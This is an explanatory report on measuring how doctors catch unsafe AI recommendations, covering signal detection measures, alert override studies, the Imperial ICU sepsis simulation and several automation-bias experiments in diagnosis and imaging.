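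The weight of advice also doesn't measure danger. If a doctor has chosen the right dose, the AI recommends ten times as much, and the doctor moves a tenth of the way towards it, the weight is 0.1, but the patient gets nearly double the right dose. Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in this measure between safe and unsafe recommendations, even though doctors were far more likely to stop the unsafe ones. Researchers should therefore report the change in dose as well.

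### Overriding as signal detection

An override rate depends both on how well people can tell bad advice from good and on how readily they override. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each recommendation seems more or less dangerous to a doctor, who overrides it if it seems dangerous enough. Unsafe recommendations usually seem more dangerous than safe ones, but some safe ones seem more dangerous than some unsafe ones, so any threshold will lead to some mistakes.

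Stopping an unsafe recommendation is a "hit", and stopping a safe one is a "false alarm". If the impressions follow normal distributions with equal spread, two formulas describe the doctor's behaviour:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions made by safe and unsafe advice. It is 0 for a doctor who can't tell the two apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the doctor's threshold. It is 0 if the threshold is midway between the two averages, negative if the doctor stops advice readily and positive if the doctor is reluctant to stop it.

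The doctors in the Imperial simulation stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. Since z(0.83) is about 0.95 and z(0.29) is about −0.55, d′ is about 1.5 and c is about −0.2. The doctors could tell safe from unsafe advice fairly well but far from perfectly, and they leaned slightly towards stopping recommendations.

In that experiment, a third of the recommendations were unsafe, and about 59% of the doctors' stops were warranted. Unsafe advice would be much rarer in a product good enough for a hospital to buy. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 recommendations are unsafe, and doctors stop the same proportions of safe and unsafe recommendations as before. They would stop about 17 unsafe recommendations and 284 safe ones, so only about 5.5% of their stops would be warranted. The percentage falls, even though the doctors' ability hasn't changed, because there are many more safe recommendations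 to stop by mistake.

The table compares these doctors with two invented groups. One group has the same sensitivity but is more reluctant to stop the AI (c = 0.5). The other stops 30% of recommendations at random.

| Per 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them unsafe | Imperial rates | Same sensitivity, more reluctant | Stopping at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe recommendations stopped | 17 | 12 | 6 |
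| Unsafe recommendations let through | 3 | 8 | 14 |
| Safe recommendations stopped | 284 | 103 | 294 |
| Override rate | 30% | 11.5% | 30% |
| Share of stops that are warranted | 5.5% | 10% | 2% |

Doctors who stop advice at random have the same override rate as doctors at the Imperial rates but let through more than four times as many unsafe recommendations, so an override rate alone is almost useless as a measure of safety. The share of stops that are warranted can also mislead, because it is highest for the reluctant doctors, who let through more than twice as many unsafe recommendations as doctors at the Imperial rates. Evaluators need to report the hit rate, the false alarm rate and an estimate of how often the real product gives unsafe advice.

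These calculations assume that doctors would behave the same way when errors are rare, but a long run of safe recommendations would probably raise c and lower d′.

Researchers define a hit in different ways. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. It counts accepting correct advice as a hit, so a positive c means reluctance to accept the AI's advice. In the Imperial example, a positive c means reluctance to stop the AI. Someone who readily overrides the AI would therefore have a positive c in the 2026 analysis but a negative c in the Imperial example.

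When the AI disagreed with them, people accepted its advice only 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. These averages give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6. Berger and colleagues conclude that people were bad at telling right advice from wrong and too reluctant to accept advice. The Imperial doctors had a higher d′, but they weren't necessarily better judges of AI, because the unsafe recommendations they saw were extreme and Berger and colleagues' figures cover only cases of disagreement.

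Signal detection also needs many cases per person. With only a few, a doctor may stop every unsafe recommendation, which makes the hit rate 1 and d′ infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of unsafe cases, and adjusts the false alarms in the same way. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used this correction in a test of whether people could recognise AI teammates.

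The correction has a large effect when each doctor sees only two unsafe and four safe recommendations, as in the Imperial simulation. A doctor who stops both unsafe recommendations and one safe one gets a d′ of about 1.5. If the doctor misses one of the unsafe recommendations, d′ falls to about 0.5, so a test this small can be used to describe a group of doctors but not to rank individual doctors.

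### Override rates for ordinary hospital alerts

Hospitals have years of experience with overrides, because doctors can dismiss prescribing software's warnings about allergies, drug interactions and unusual doses. Most of this software follows fixed rules and is much simpler than current AI, but the problem of judging whether an override was right is the same.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts, and reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. In a study by Nanji and colleagues, doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 60% of drug interaction alerts, but reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the interaction overrides. A hospital that looked only at override rates would have worried more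 about the allergy alerts, even though most of those overrides were judged appropriate.

To judge overrides, researchers usually ask a group of doctors, pharmacists and nurses to agree on criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and earlier research. Reviewers then compare each override with the patient's records. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, for example, a researcher extracted the details of 300 overrides, a senior doctor reviewed each one, and a third reviewer helped settle disagreements. The reviewers knew the sample might include doctors who often overrode alerts, but they didn't know any individual doctor's override rate.

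Reviewers don't always agree. Researchers measure agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed reported kappas between 0.79 and 0.97, which is excellent. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) reported much lower agreement in a Seoul emergency department, with a kappa of 0.47 for whether an alert was relevant to the patient and only 0.28 for whether the doctor had responded appropriately. The software didn't ask doctors why they had overridden an alert, so the reviewers had to work out the reasons from the records.

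Recorded reasons for overrides make reviewers' work easier, but they aren't always reliable. Poly and colleagues found that "will monitor" was among the most common reasons. A doctor in a hurry might choose this from a menu without intending to monitor anything, so reviewers need to check whether the monitoring took place.

Park and colleagues' results also show why the share of justified overrides isn't enough on its own. Doctors overrode 355 of the 382 alerts in the study, and reviewers considered 340 of these overrides, or 96%, justified. The other 15 overrides were all of clinically relevant alerts. Only 28 alerts were relevant, so doctors overrode more than half of them. The researchers chose 20 kinds of alert that doctors often overrode, so these figures don't describe the whole hospital.

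Software logs can undercount overrides. In a study by Park and colleagues, the log showed that doctors had overridden 200 of the 382 alerts and changed their orders after the other 182. When the researchers checked the records, they found that many doctors had cancelled an order after an alert and then prescribed the same thing again within 48 hours. They counted these cases as overrides too, so at least 155 of the 182 apparently accepted alerts were in fact overrides. In a simulation, researchers should likewise record both the doctor's response to the alert and what the patient finally receives.

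Judging overrides should be easier in a simulation, because a panel has already agreed which recommendations are unsafe. But a doctor may override safe advice for a good reason that the panel didn't consider. Reviewers can watch the recording and judge the decision on what the doctor knew at the time. They should judge it before learning whether the advice was meant to be safe, or they may approve every override of unsafe advice, even when the doctor was right only by luck.

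### Errors people would have made anyway

A first answer shows whether a doctor had already made the AI's mistake, but asking for one can change how the doctor uses the advice. The alternative is to compare people who saw the wrong suggestion with people who didn't:

effect of the wrong suggestion = matches among those who saw it − matches among those who did not

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, ran the AI in every consultation but hid its suggestions in some of them. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors' first-choice diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden. So about 39 of the 56 percentage points of agreement would probably have occurred without the AI's influence. Only the remaining 17 points can be attributed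 to showing the suggestion, and that difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19).

Such a high background rate isn't surprising, because the AI heard the same conversation as the doctor, and a misleading symptom or a question the doctor forgot to ask could lead both to the same mistake. When researchers write the errors themselves, the background rate depends on how tempting each error is, so they need to measure it separately for each case.

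The same correction also matters for simpler measures. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of a person's final decisions that match the AI's. If a person and an AI are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on 82% of questions even if the person never sees the AI's answers.

Researchers can also test the same people with and without AI. Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, asked 21 specialists to diagnose growths in 504 colonoscopy videos, first without the AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with it. The gap made it harder to remember their first answers. When the AI was right, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 3.48 times as high with its help. When the AI was wrong, the odds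 were 0.54 times as high. A specialist who would get 60% of these difficult cases right alone would get about 45% right after seeing the wrong advice.

This design removes differences between people, but everyone worked without the AI's diagnosis first, so practice may have affected the second session. People also sometimes change their minds about an image without any advice. A group that judged the videos twice without AI would have shown how much of the change came from judging them a second time.

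### Missed warnings, slow detection and incomplete recovery

Omission errors don't fit neatly into the outcome table, because the AI gives no advice for the person to accept or reject. They are again best measured by comparing people who have the AI with people who don't. Suppose nurses using an AI monitor miss a patient's falling blood pressure in 35% of the simulations where the AI fails to warn them. If nurses who know the monitor is off miss it in 20%, the estimated effect of relying on the monitor is 15 percentage points. Without the second group, evaluators might blame the AI for all the missed cases or for none.

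The experimenters also have to decide when a late response counts as a miss. With a five-minute limit, a nurse who responds after six minutes is counted as missing the problem, despite being only 90 seconds slower than one who responds in four and a half. Recording the time to detection preserves how small that difference is. Timing should start when the error or the patient's decline first becomes visible, and stop at the first clear sign that someone has noticed, such as a question, a repeated blood test or a changed order.

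Average detection times can be misleading because they leave out teams that never notice the error. Suppose nine out of ten teams notice an error with one display, taking 60 seconds on average, while only four out of ten notice it with another, taking 30 seconds on average. The second display looks twice as fast, even though most teams using it missed the error. Evaluators should instead report the share of teams that had noticed after 30 seconds, one minute, two minutes and so on. This still measures only when someone first visibly reacts, and a junior doctor may notice an error well before daring to mention it.

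*Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues, 2018) lists similar measures for people working with robots and other machines, including how often an operator intervenes, where the operator looks and how long parts of the task wait for attention. Intervention frequency has the same weakness as an override rate, because it doesn't distinguish necessary from unnecessary interventions.

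Noticing an error doesn't always protect the patient. In the potassium scenario, a doctor might reject the AI's advice to start insulin but forget to replace the potassium. The override is justified, but the patient is still in danger. Evaluators should also record the time from detection to a safe plan, and whether anyone carried the plan out. If the scene ends as soon as the doctor rejects the advice, evaluators can't measure recovery from the error.

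### Requests for help, eye tracking and questionnaires

A doctor who is unsure about the AI's advice may ask a colleague, which is often the safest response. In the Imperial simulation, doctors stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations, and the share counted as caught rises to 92% if requests for a senior opinion are included. The higher figure is accurate only if a senior doctor would be available and would reject the advice. Doctors also asked for help in 40% of cases before they had seen any recommendation, so some of the later requests probably had little to do with the AI's error. It is better to report stops and requests for help separately, and to compare requests before and after the advice.

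Eye tracking can show whether a person looked at the AI's advice, or at the test result that contradicted it. This helps explain errors. A doctor who never looked at the potassium result needs a different remedy from one who looked at it and still started insulin. But a person can look at something without understanding it, and a long look may mean suspicion, confusion or slow reading.

Eye-tracking equipment also fails for some people. Festor and colleagues obtained usable data from only 19 of their 38 doctors. They saw no evidence of bias from the missing data, but senior doctors made up 55% of all participants and only 32% of those with usable data. The eye-tracking results therefore mostly describe junior doctors.

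Questionnaires are the easiest measure to collect but the least direct. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 also asked for ratings such as confidence or trust, but people can trust an AI in general and still reject a particular recommendation. Schemmer and colleagues point out that people can also follow advice from an AI they don't trust if it seems the best option available.

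*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's ratings of their own reliance and how often they followed the AI's advice. The ratings therefore explained only about 18% of the variation between people in how often they followed it. Questionnaires are more useful for finding out why someone followed or rejected advice, but people may invent a sensible reason afterwards, so experimenters should ask soon after the decision.

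## A full-scale test with intensive care doctors and unsafe AI doses

The Imperial College London simulation, published in 2025, used most of these measures in one experiment. Festor and colleagues recruited 38 intensive care doctors, 21 senior (with at least five years in intensive care) and 17 junior. Each doctor treated six simulated patients with sepsis, and the AI's advice was unsafe in 76 of the 228 trials.

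The same research group had already built the AI Clinician, a real system that recommends sepsis treatment. According to the experiment's registry entry, Imperial College London's *Impact and Safety of AI in Decision Making in the ICU*, the researchers planned to describe a hypothetical AI instead. The warning that nobody had tested this AI prospectively made it believable that the AI could give unsafe advice.

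### Six patients, each with safe and unsafe advice

The six cases formed a virtual ward round. For each patient, the doctor carried out an examination and chose doses. A large television beside the bed then showed the AI's doses with four explanations, and the doctor chose again.

The researchers had written a safe and an unsafe recommendation for every patient. The table gives fluid in millilitres per hour and vasopressor in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

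| Patient | Safe fluid | Safe vasopressor | Unsafe fluid | Unsafe vasopressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 50, pneumonia | 900 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Woman of 84, urinary infection | 70 | 0.09 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Woman of 42, Covid and a new infection | 50 | 0.04 | 100 | 0.54 |
| Man of 63, perforated colon | 236 | 0.38 | 20 | 0 |
| Woman of 33, infected heart valves | 30 | 0.02 | 278 | 0.47 |
| Man of 29, flesh-eating infection | 0 | 0.19 | 377 | 0.02 |

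Some of the unsafe doses were far too high and others far too low, so doctors couldn't catch every error just by watching for overdoses. The 84-year-old would have received more than eight times the safe dose of vasopressor. The man with the perforated colon was in shock and already on a high dose, and the unsafe advice was to stop the drug.

The last question was whether the doctor would stop the AI from giving its doses automatically. The answer shows whether the doctor thought a dose was dangerous or only disagreed with it, because a doctor may prefer a slightly lower dose without thinking the AI's would harm anyone.

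### How often doctors stopped the AI

| | After safe advice | After unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop the AI's doses | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor asked for a senior or second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in fluid (mL per hour) | 80 | 40 |
| Average change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The doctors stopped about 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations. Doctors in a pilot had agreed with 93% of the researchers' ratings of advice as safe or unsafe, so in one or two of the other 13 cases, the doctors may have disagreed with the rating rather than missed an error.

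In their abstract, Festor and colleagues write that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, compared with 29% for safe advice. The 92% is a share of recommendations, not clinicians, and it includes requests for senior help, while the 29% includes only stops. Doctors asked for help after 36% of safe recommendations, so counting both responses for safe advice too would give between 36% and 65%. The fair comparison counts only stops for both, which gives 83% for unsafe advice and 29% for safe advice.

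Doctors changed at least one dose in 105 of the 228 trials, or 46%. Before seeing any advice, the 19 doctors with usable eye-tracking data chose doses that differed from the whole group's average by about 217 mL of fluid per hour and 0.04 micrograms of vasopressor. Doctors changed their fluid doses by much less than this initial disagreement after seeing the AI's advice, but after unsafe advice, the average change in vasopressor was about twice the initial disagreement.

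Festor and colleagues suggest that unsafe advice had less influence because it differed so much from normal practice. This explanation fits the results for fluid doses better than those for vasopressor doses. The vasopressor average could reflect many doctors moving slightly towards an enormous dose, or a few moving a long way towards it.

### Asking a senior and listening to the nurse

Doctors asked for a second opinion 40% of the time before any advice and 57% of the time after unsafe advice. After safe advice the rate was 36%, though the drop from 40% could be due to chance. Juniors asked 70% of the time, compared with 28% for seniors.

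Junior doctors stopped 79% of the AI's unsafe advice and seniors stopped 83%. When requests for help are also counted, the figures are 94% for juniors and 91% for seniors. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Festor and colleagues conclude that juniors should perhaps use some tools only if they can reach a senior doctor. That is sensible, although the seniors in the study failed to stop about one in six unsafe recommendations.

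Doctors did not clearly ask for help more often when they had missed an error. The published percentages imply that they asked about 7 of the 13 times they let unsafe advice through (54%) and about 36 of the 63 times they stopped it (57%). In one of the six cases, however, the unsafe advice visibly shifted the group's vasopressor doses, and the shift seemed to disappear when the researchers left out doctors who had asked for help. The doctors whom the AI swayed most may therefore have known they were unsure, but 13 missed errors are too few to be sure of this.

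In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse waited until the doctor had decided whether to stop the AI, then made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. If the doctor wanted to stop the unsafe doses, the nurse said that the AI had seen thousands more patients than they had, asked what the point of new technology was if nobody used it, and wondered how the family would react if staff had gone against the AI. If the doctor was willing to let the doses through, the nurse argued for stopping them.

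Thirty-six of the 38 doctors kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, had first stopped the unsafe advice but then accepted it. With so few doctors, the true share who would change their minds could be from about 1% to 18%.

No doctor changed in the safer direction. If the 13 missed errors were split evenly between the cases with and without the nurse's challenge, six or seven doctors heard a colleague question a dangerous dose and still let it go ahead. That is at least as worrying as the two juniors, because hospitals count on colleagues to catch each other's mistakes.

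The nurse's arguments were general, however. A real nurse might have pointed at the blood pressure on the monitor, which would probably persuade more doctors than a remark about the AI's design. A respected consultant arguing for the AI might also have swayed more than two juniors. Festor and colleagues think a short briefing on the technology's benefits, limits and legal position could have protected those two, but they didn't test one.

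### More looking at the advice, but not at the chart

The eye-tracking glasses recorded fixations, the moments when the eyes hold still on one spot, as a sign of attention. The 19 doctors with usable data, mostly juniors, fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times after unsafe advice appeared, 37% more than the 704 times after safe advice.

The doctors did not look at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues saw no sign that doctors wanted to work out why the advice might be wrong. But the doctors had just examined the patient and chosen their own doses, so they would have little need to reread the chart to see that a recommendation ten times too high was wrong. A subtler error might have led more doctors to check the chart again, or they might have missed the error because they didn't check.

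Looking more doesn't necessarily mean thinking more, either. People usually blink less when they concentrate, but these doctors blinked about 24 times a minute while looking at the AI's advice and explanations, compared with 12 times a minute while looking at the patient, chart and monitor.

In the companion paper, Nagendran and colleagues examined whether the explanations helped. One explanation showed how much higher the AI rated its own doses than the alternatives, and another gave the predicted effect on the short-term risk of death. A third listed the five pieces of patient data that most influenced the advice, and a fourth listed the three most influential training examples.

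Doctors' fixations on the AI's explanations averaged 94 in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Supporters of explainable AI hope that doctors will reject unsafe advice after finding a flaw in its explanation. Doctors who did this would presumably look at explanations more when the advice was unsafe. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that 19 doctors were too few to detect such a difference. The increase of a quarter could therefore be real, and the result does not show that doctors ignored the explanations.

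A bigger problem with using this experiment to judge explanations is that each patient's explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so they didn't reflect the reasoning behind the dangerous dose. Every doctor also saw explanations in every case, so there is no stop rate without explanations to compare with the 83%. Nagendran and colleagues kept the explanations the same because varying their quality would have required many more experimental conditions, and another experiment of that kind had needed 12. They suggest that six might be enough, with safe and unsafe advice each paired with a good explanation, a poor one or none.

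In the questionnaire, the doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but their ratings of each type were unrelated to how much they had looked at it. A vendor who relied on a survey would have reported that doctors valued the explanations, without learning whether they used them.

An earlier experiment by the same team did compare advice with and without an explanation. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, gave 86 intensive care doctors written sepsis cases. Doctors who saw the AI's advice chose fluid doses that differed by 90 mL per hour from those of doctors without it. With a simple explanation added, the difference was 85 mL per hour, so the explanation didn't make the advice more persuasive. But none of the advice was deliberately dangerous, so the result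 doesn't show whether an explanation helps doctors spot a dangerous dose.

### Which way the design pushed the results

Most of the simulation's artificial features probably made unsafe advice easier to stop, so the 17% that doctors let through is closer to a minimum than to a typical rate.

The size of the errors probably mattered most. Nagendran and colleagues made them extreme to find a lower bound on how often doctors would follow dangerous advice. Festor and colleagues add that it is hard to establish exactly which doses cause harm and to recruit large numbers of doctors. These are good reasons for using extreme errors, but the 83% figure shouldn't be applied to ordinary ones.

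A newer experiment with written cases shows that doctors can respond differently to less extreme errors. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical care doctors imperfect advice from a real model on difficult sepsis cases. Doctors who saw a single recommended treatment chose exactly that treatment 27% of the time, compared with 8% for doctors without advice. The increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor.

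Yet these doctors chose a treatment that an expert panel rated best in 56% of decisions, compared with 32% if they had always followed the AI. Doctors without advice chose a best treatment 47% of the time, which was not significantly different from 56%. When the advice was poor, many seemed to choose a neighbouring treatment, such as the recommended fluids with a different vasopressor plan, and this was often a better choice. Asking doctors about stopping the AI, as the Imperial simulation did, can't capture this partial use. The cases were also chosen for their difficulty, so the two experiments differ in more than the size of the errors.

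The lack of time pressure probably helped the Imperial doctors too, though the evidence is less clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Half the images had a time limit. Wrong advice overturned a correct first answer about 7% of the time. This was no more common under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger and the experts relied more on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier research on time pressure is mixed, and that in some experiments people relied less on automation when time was short. In intensive care, a hurried doctor might also be slower to ask for a second opinion. Festor and colleagues accept that no simulation suite can fully reproduce the competing demands of a real unit, but argue that theirs came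 much closer than written cases do.

It is harder to say which way the single decision per patient biased the results. On a real ward, a doctor who accepts a wrong dose may see the blood pressure climb and correct the dose within minutes. The simulation gave doctors no chance to correct a mistake, so it may exaggerate the harm. But a doctor who receives advice every hour through a long shift may stop checking it, which a single decision would not reveal. Festor and colleagues chose one decision because each further step would have multiplied the possible scenarios and left fewer comparable cases to analyse.

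Telling doctors that nobody had tested the AI prospectively probably made them more cautious about all its advice, which would raise the stop rate for safe and unsafe doses alike without making doctors better at telling the two apart. The effect may be modest, because doctors in the 2023 experiment rated evidence from randomised trials as only slightly more important for using an AI than observational evidence (3.3 versus 3.0 out of 5). The warning was fair for an experimental system, but a hospital that buys a product after a successful trial will introduce it more favourably, and its staff may stop less of the unsafe advice.

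The question about stopping the AI may have had a similar effect. After every case, a researcher essentially asked the doctor whether the advice was dangerous. Nobody asks this on a normal shift, and some doctors may have noticed a problem only because they were asked.

Festor and colleagues more firmly defend asking doctors to set hourly doses. This unfamiliar task might have made doctors either more hesitant or more willing to defer to the AI. But the AI systems under development for sepsis usually recommend doses directly, so doctors will face the same task if such systems reach hospitals.

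The sample limits the precision of these rates. The published 95% confidence interval for the 83% is 75% to 91%, but it is calculated as if the 76 unsafe trials were independent, even though each doctor contributed two. If each doctor's two responses always matched, the interval would widen to roughly 71% to 95%. The doctors were volunteers, recruited mostly through one hospital trust. About a fifth had experience of AI research, but this made no detectable difference to the main results.

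## Results from screen-based simulations and written cases

Experiments at a screen have mostly given less reassuring results than those from the Imperial suite, where doctors stopped 83% of dangerous recommendations. In the best-known one, inexperienced radiologists judged mammograms correctly only about 20% of the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The experiments also differ in the AI's errors, the participants and the questions the researchers asked, so the suite's realism may not explain the difference in results.

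### A voice assistant for family doctors

The study by Cusacovich and colleagues came closest to an ordinary consultation. In spring 2025, 13 family doctors in Madrid each held 20 consultations from home, talking through a headset to a patient played by a language model. The model answered only what the doctor asked, gave examination findings on request and refused scans and laboratory tests. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, the doctor could see an AI assistant that listened in and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to try. After each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses, which three other family doctors marked without knowing whether the assistant had been visible.

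Doctors gave at least one correct diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, after adjustment for differences between doctors and between cases. The gain was 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). Their first choice was correct in 57.0% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations took about half a minute longer with the assistant.

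The researchers did not need to plant errors in this study, because the assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations. As the chapter on measurement explained, doctors' first diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion more often when they could see the suggestion (55.8% against 38.8%), but the difference was not statistically significant (confidence interval −3 to +37 percentage points).

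In the raw counts, doctors' first diagnosis matched a correct suggestion 82% of the time when they could see it and 64% when it was hidden. For wrong suggestions, the figures were 57% and 40%. Seeing a suggestion therefore seems to have drawn doctors towards it about as strongly when it was wrong as when it was right. If that holds up in a larger study, the doctors benefited because the assistant was right more often than wrong, not because they could tell which suggestions to trust.

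The main weakness is the comparison group. The researchers told doctors not to use any other diagnostic aid, with or without the assistant. Family doctors can normally check a guideline, search the internet or ask a colleague. In the 2024 GPT-4 trial, where both groups kept their usual reference sources, the model added only 2 points. Some of the 12-point gain may therefore come from having any help at all, and Cusacovich and colleagues accept that their design can't show how much.

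One of the study's authors works for Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant. Biased scoring is unlikely, because the judges didn't know which diagnoses came from assisted consultations and the researchers have published the data and code. The company's interest is a bigger concern for the study's design, because a comparison with doctors who can't look anything up favours the product.

Cusacovich and colleagues also report that the assistant helped most on hard cases, adding 44 points in the hardest quarter and subtracting 8 in the easiest. This result is much less solid than it looks, because they called a case hard if doctors without the assistant had got it wrong, and each case had only about three such consultations. A case that three doctors missed through bad luck would count as hard, and the next doctors would probably do better on it even if the assistant were useless. The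 same problem makes the assistant look harmful on easy cases. The researchers recognise this and treat the finding as a hypothesis.

### Planted errors for doctors with AI training

All 44 doctors in the Lahore trial, by Qazi and colleagues, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They then had 75 minutes for the six written cases and could use both ChatGPT's advice and conventional references. For half of the doctors, ChatGPT's advice was flawed on three of the cases.

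In the trial's report, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors' diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with unmodified advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with unmodified advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

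These averages understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if the groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. About 30% of the doctors never consulted ChatGPT. If the errors didn't lower their scores, the gap among those who did consult it was about 40 points. The published averages can't confirm either assumption, but these estimates show how much the measured effect can shrink when advice is optional and only some cases contain errors.

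However, the gap combines the harm of wrong advice with the lost benefit of good advice, because the comparison group had good advice on the three flawed cases. The chest X-ray experiment by Lyell and colleagues separates the two effects. Its 34 medical students diagnosed 60% of cases correctly with no AI, 81% with right advice and 49% with wrong advice. Accuracy with wrong advice was 32 points lower than with right advice, but only 11 points lower than with no AI. With only about 100 diagnoses in each condition, even the 11-point difference could be partly chance.

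The Lahore trial's results can't be split in the same way because it had no unaided group. It also had no group without the 20-hour course. The trial shows that trained doctors can be misled, but they may still have been misled less often than untrained doctors would have been.

### Wrong advice about images

A 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists for automation bias. Each suggestion they saw was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding looks. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% among the least experienced and 46% among the most experienced.

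Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how the radiologists would have done on the same images alone. If the images with wrong suggestions happened to be harder, their difficulty caused part of the fall. Difficulty is unlikely to explain all of such a large fall, but 60 points probably overstates the harm from the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* classifies the evidence that relying on AI impairs performance as coming from single or limited studies.

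A smaller experiment on brain scans, with only nine readers, did include readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in weakened arteries, in 20 scans with and without AI marks. On some scans, the marks pointed to harmless variations in the arteries. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false marks. The number fell from 18 to 14 for readers with moderate experience and stayed at 19 for the most experienced.

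A much larger experiment tested whether clinicians could use an explanation to detect a bad model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged why patients had respiratory failure. They saw written case details, a chest X-ray and an AI's rating for pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Half also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray had most influenced the AI.

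Clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The researchers also trained some models to be biased. One rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted signs of age such as low bone density instead of the lungs. Biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding heatmaps did not restore it.

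This result is a serious setback for the common regulatory hope that clinicians can review an AI's logic if developers make it transparent, as the US Food and Drug Administration has asked them to do. Sarah Jabbour, who led the experiment, points out that a clinician has to understand both what the explanation shows and what that implies about the model. A bright patch over a shoulder bone, for example, may look like a technical oddity. The main limitation is that the experiment tested only one kind of explanation. A sentence such as "this rating is based mainly on the patient's age" might have been easier to act on.

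In the newest breast-imaging experiment, by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, 20 trainee radiologists read the AI's risk estimate and a description of the findings, without seeing any images. They then chose a BI-RADS category and decided what to do next, such as a biopsy or another scan. Ten were in their first three years of training, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging.

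The early trainees chose the right plan 77% of the time when the AI's estimate was right and 45% when it was wrong. For cancers that the AI rated too low, their accuracy fell from 23 of 25 decisions to 12 of 25. The advanced trainees' accuracy barely changed, at 91% and 89%. They rated their confidence in the wrong estimates at a median of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among the early trainees.

When trainees chose the right BI-RADS category despite a wrong estimate from the AI, they still followed the AI's wrong plan in 19% of decisions. A test that scored only the category would have missed these errors. The study's weaknesses are its small sample, its lack of cases without AI, and its anonymous online form, which meant the researchers couldn't tell whether anyone had looked up the answers.

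The table shows how much the choice of comparison matters.

| Experiment | Measure | No AI | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues, medical students | Correct diagnosis | 60% | 81% | 49% |
| University of Michigan, hospital clinicians | Correct diagnosis | 73% | about 76% (standard model) | about 62% (biased model) |
| Brain scans, inexperienced readers | Rated unremarkable | 63% | – | 23% |
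| Brain scans, most experienced readers | Rated unremarkable | 63% | – | 63% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, least experienced | Correct category | – | about 80% | about 20% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, most experienced | Correct category | – | about 80% | about 46% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, early trainees | Correct plan | – | 77% | 45% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, advanced trainees | Correct plan | – | 91% | 89% |

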